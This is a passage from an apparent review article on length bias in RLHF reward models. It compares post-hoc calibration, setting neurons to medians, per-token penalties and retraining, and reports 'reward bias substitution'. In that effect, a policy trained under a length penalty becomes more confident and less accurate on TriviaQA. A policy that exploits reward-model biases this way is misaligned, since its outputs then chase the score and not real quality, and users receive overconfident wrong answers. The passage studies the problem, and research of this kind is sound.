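An older method, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), estimates how the score changes with length across many responses and subtracts that effect. Its developers report better policies in all four set-ups they tried. Fein and colleagues found that it reduced the average pooled correlation on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04 but slightly raised the average within-prompt correlation, from 0.10 to 0.12. Removing a trend across all prompts can create a new one among the answers to a single prompt. On GSM8K, the method lowered the accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B's selections from 71.5% to 67.9%.

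### Fixing individual neurons instead

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* makes a similar correction at many points inside the reward model. The method adjusts neurons, the individual units in the model's internal calculations, that track one of five features: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. To find them, the researchers recorded every neuron's output for 500 examples and selected the neurons whose outputs correlated most strongly, positively or negatively, with each feature. When scoring a new response, they set the selected neurons to their median values, so that these neurons have the same output for every response.

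The method changed 1.7% of the neurons in a 2-billion-parameter reward model and 0.085% in a larger one, FsfairX. Most neurons that tracked the features were in the early layers. Unlike probe nulling, the method needs no matched pairs of answers, but a neuron that correlates with length may also have a useful function.

The study then had each reward model choose the best and worst of five responses to each of about 60,000 prompts. The researchers trained a language model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. The table shows the results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained on FsfairX's choices. A judge compared its responses with GPT-4 Turbo's.

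| Scores used to choose the pairs | Average response length (characters) | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 1,968 | 32.1% | 26.1% |
| Uncorrected | 2,368 | 49.7% | 37.8% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 1,881 | 46.9% | 44.0% |
| Length regression from 2024 | 1,929 | 47.1% | 43.1% |
| Neurons set to medians | 2,345 | 51.2% | 39.5% |

Training with the uncorrected reward model made the policy's responses 400 characters longer. Setting neurons to their medians improved both win rates but shortened the responses by only 23 characters, so it is a poor remedy for verbosity in this set-up. The length penalty and the regression made responses shorter than they were before DPO. These two methods had the best length-controlled win rates but lower ordinary win rates, so the best method depends on whether the judge's preference for longer responses counts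 as bias.

The intervention also raised scores on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, in three of four set-ups, but by no more than 1 point. These experiments and the tests of probe nulling used different reward models, so they don't show which correction works better. Neither study tested one-word answers.

### Can correcting one preference strengthen another?

The main objection to this kind of correction comes from a later paper led by Lamparth and Fein, who also led the work on probe nulling. They argue that removing one unwanted feature from a reward can push the policy towards another, an effect they call reward bias substitution.

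Their evidence comes from the same training set-up with Skywork-Llama-8B, now with a penalty for length:

reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They trained policies with λ at 0, 4 and 8. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one.

| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
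| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy became more confident and much less accurate on factual questions. Its accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions didn't change, so it probably hadn't lost the knowledge. It also showed no clear change in how often it gave way to the user.

The researchers' explanation is that shorter responses have fewer hedges, and reward models favour the confidence that remains. That fits the penalty for hedging in the earlier tests, but the experiment doesn't isolate this effect. Hedges take up tokens, so a length penalty could remove them even if the reward model scored hedged and unhedged answers equally. The loss of accuracy could also come from leaving out reasoning that helps the policy reach an answer. If the run were repeated with the hedging direction nulled and confidence stayed at 0.80, the reward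 model's preference would be the likely cause.

The paper also has a mathematical argument that a fixed benchmark can't detect such a side effect. Suppose a response has three properties, length, confidence and true quality, which vary in bell curves, and the reward model adds them together. Removing length from the sum then changes the trained policy as follows:

- change in average confidence = −(covariance of length and confidence) / β
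- change in average quality = −(covariance of length and quality) / β

The covariances describe the starting policy's responses. A negative covariance between length and confidence means that longer responses tend to be less confident. If that covariance is −0.1 and β is 0.5, the correction raises average confidence by 0.2. For a different starting policy with a covariance of +0.1, the same correction lowers average confidence by 0.2. A benchmark with a fixed set of responses gives the same result in both cases, because it doesn't use responses from the policy that developers will train.

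Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model with at least two starting policies, through best-of-N selection or a short training run. They also recommend reporting confidence, agreement with the user and accuracy as well as length. None of the 30 papers they surveyed reported enough information to show that a correction had removed one bias without strengthening another.

The argument proves that substitution can happen, not that it usually does. The training experiment also penalized every token, whereas probe nulling targets a direction in the hidden state. Nobody has yet reported whether a policy trained with a nulled reward model becomes overconfident.

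### When an answer needs to be long

Some questions need long answers, so a correction that lowers the score of every long response will make mistakes on them. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier attempts to remove length bias made reward models less accurate because they neglected the legitimate influence of length. The paper proposes an adaptive correction that does not treat all length as a fault.

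The results for FsfairX on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of responses, show how much a correction can reduce accuracy. The more elaborate response is the better one in the easy part and the worse one in the hard part. The length regression from 2024 raised accuracy on the hard part from 49.8% to 80.1% but lowered it on the easy part from 88.4% to 59.6%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 71%, so the correction mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. Setting neurons to their medians changed accuracy on each part by less than 1 point, so it avoided the large loss on the easy part but left the errors on the hard part almost uncorrected.

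Retraining the reward model can correct length bias more selectively. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* reports that policies produced more concise outputs after the reward model was trained on pairs with similar content but different lengths and pairs with similar lengths but different content.

A penalty per token is especially unsuitable for discouraging filler in short answers. At λ = 8, the two extra tokens in "It is Rome" lower the score by 0.16 points, while a 300-token explanation of why Rome became Italy's capital lowers it by 24. A penalty large enough to discourage "It is" would make almost any explanation score badly, even one the user had asked for.
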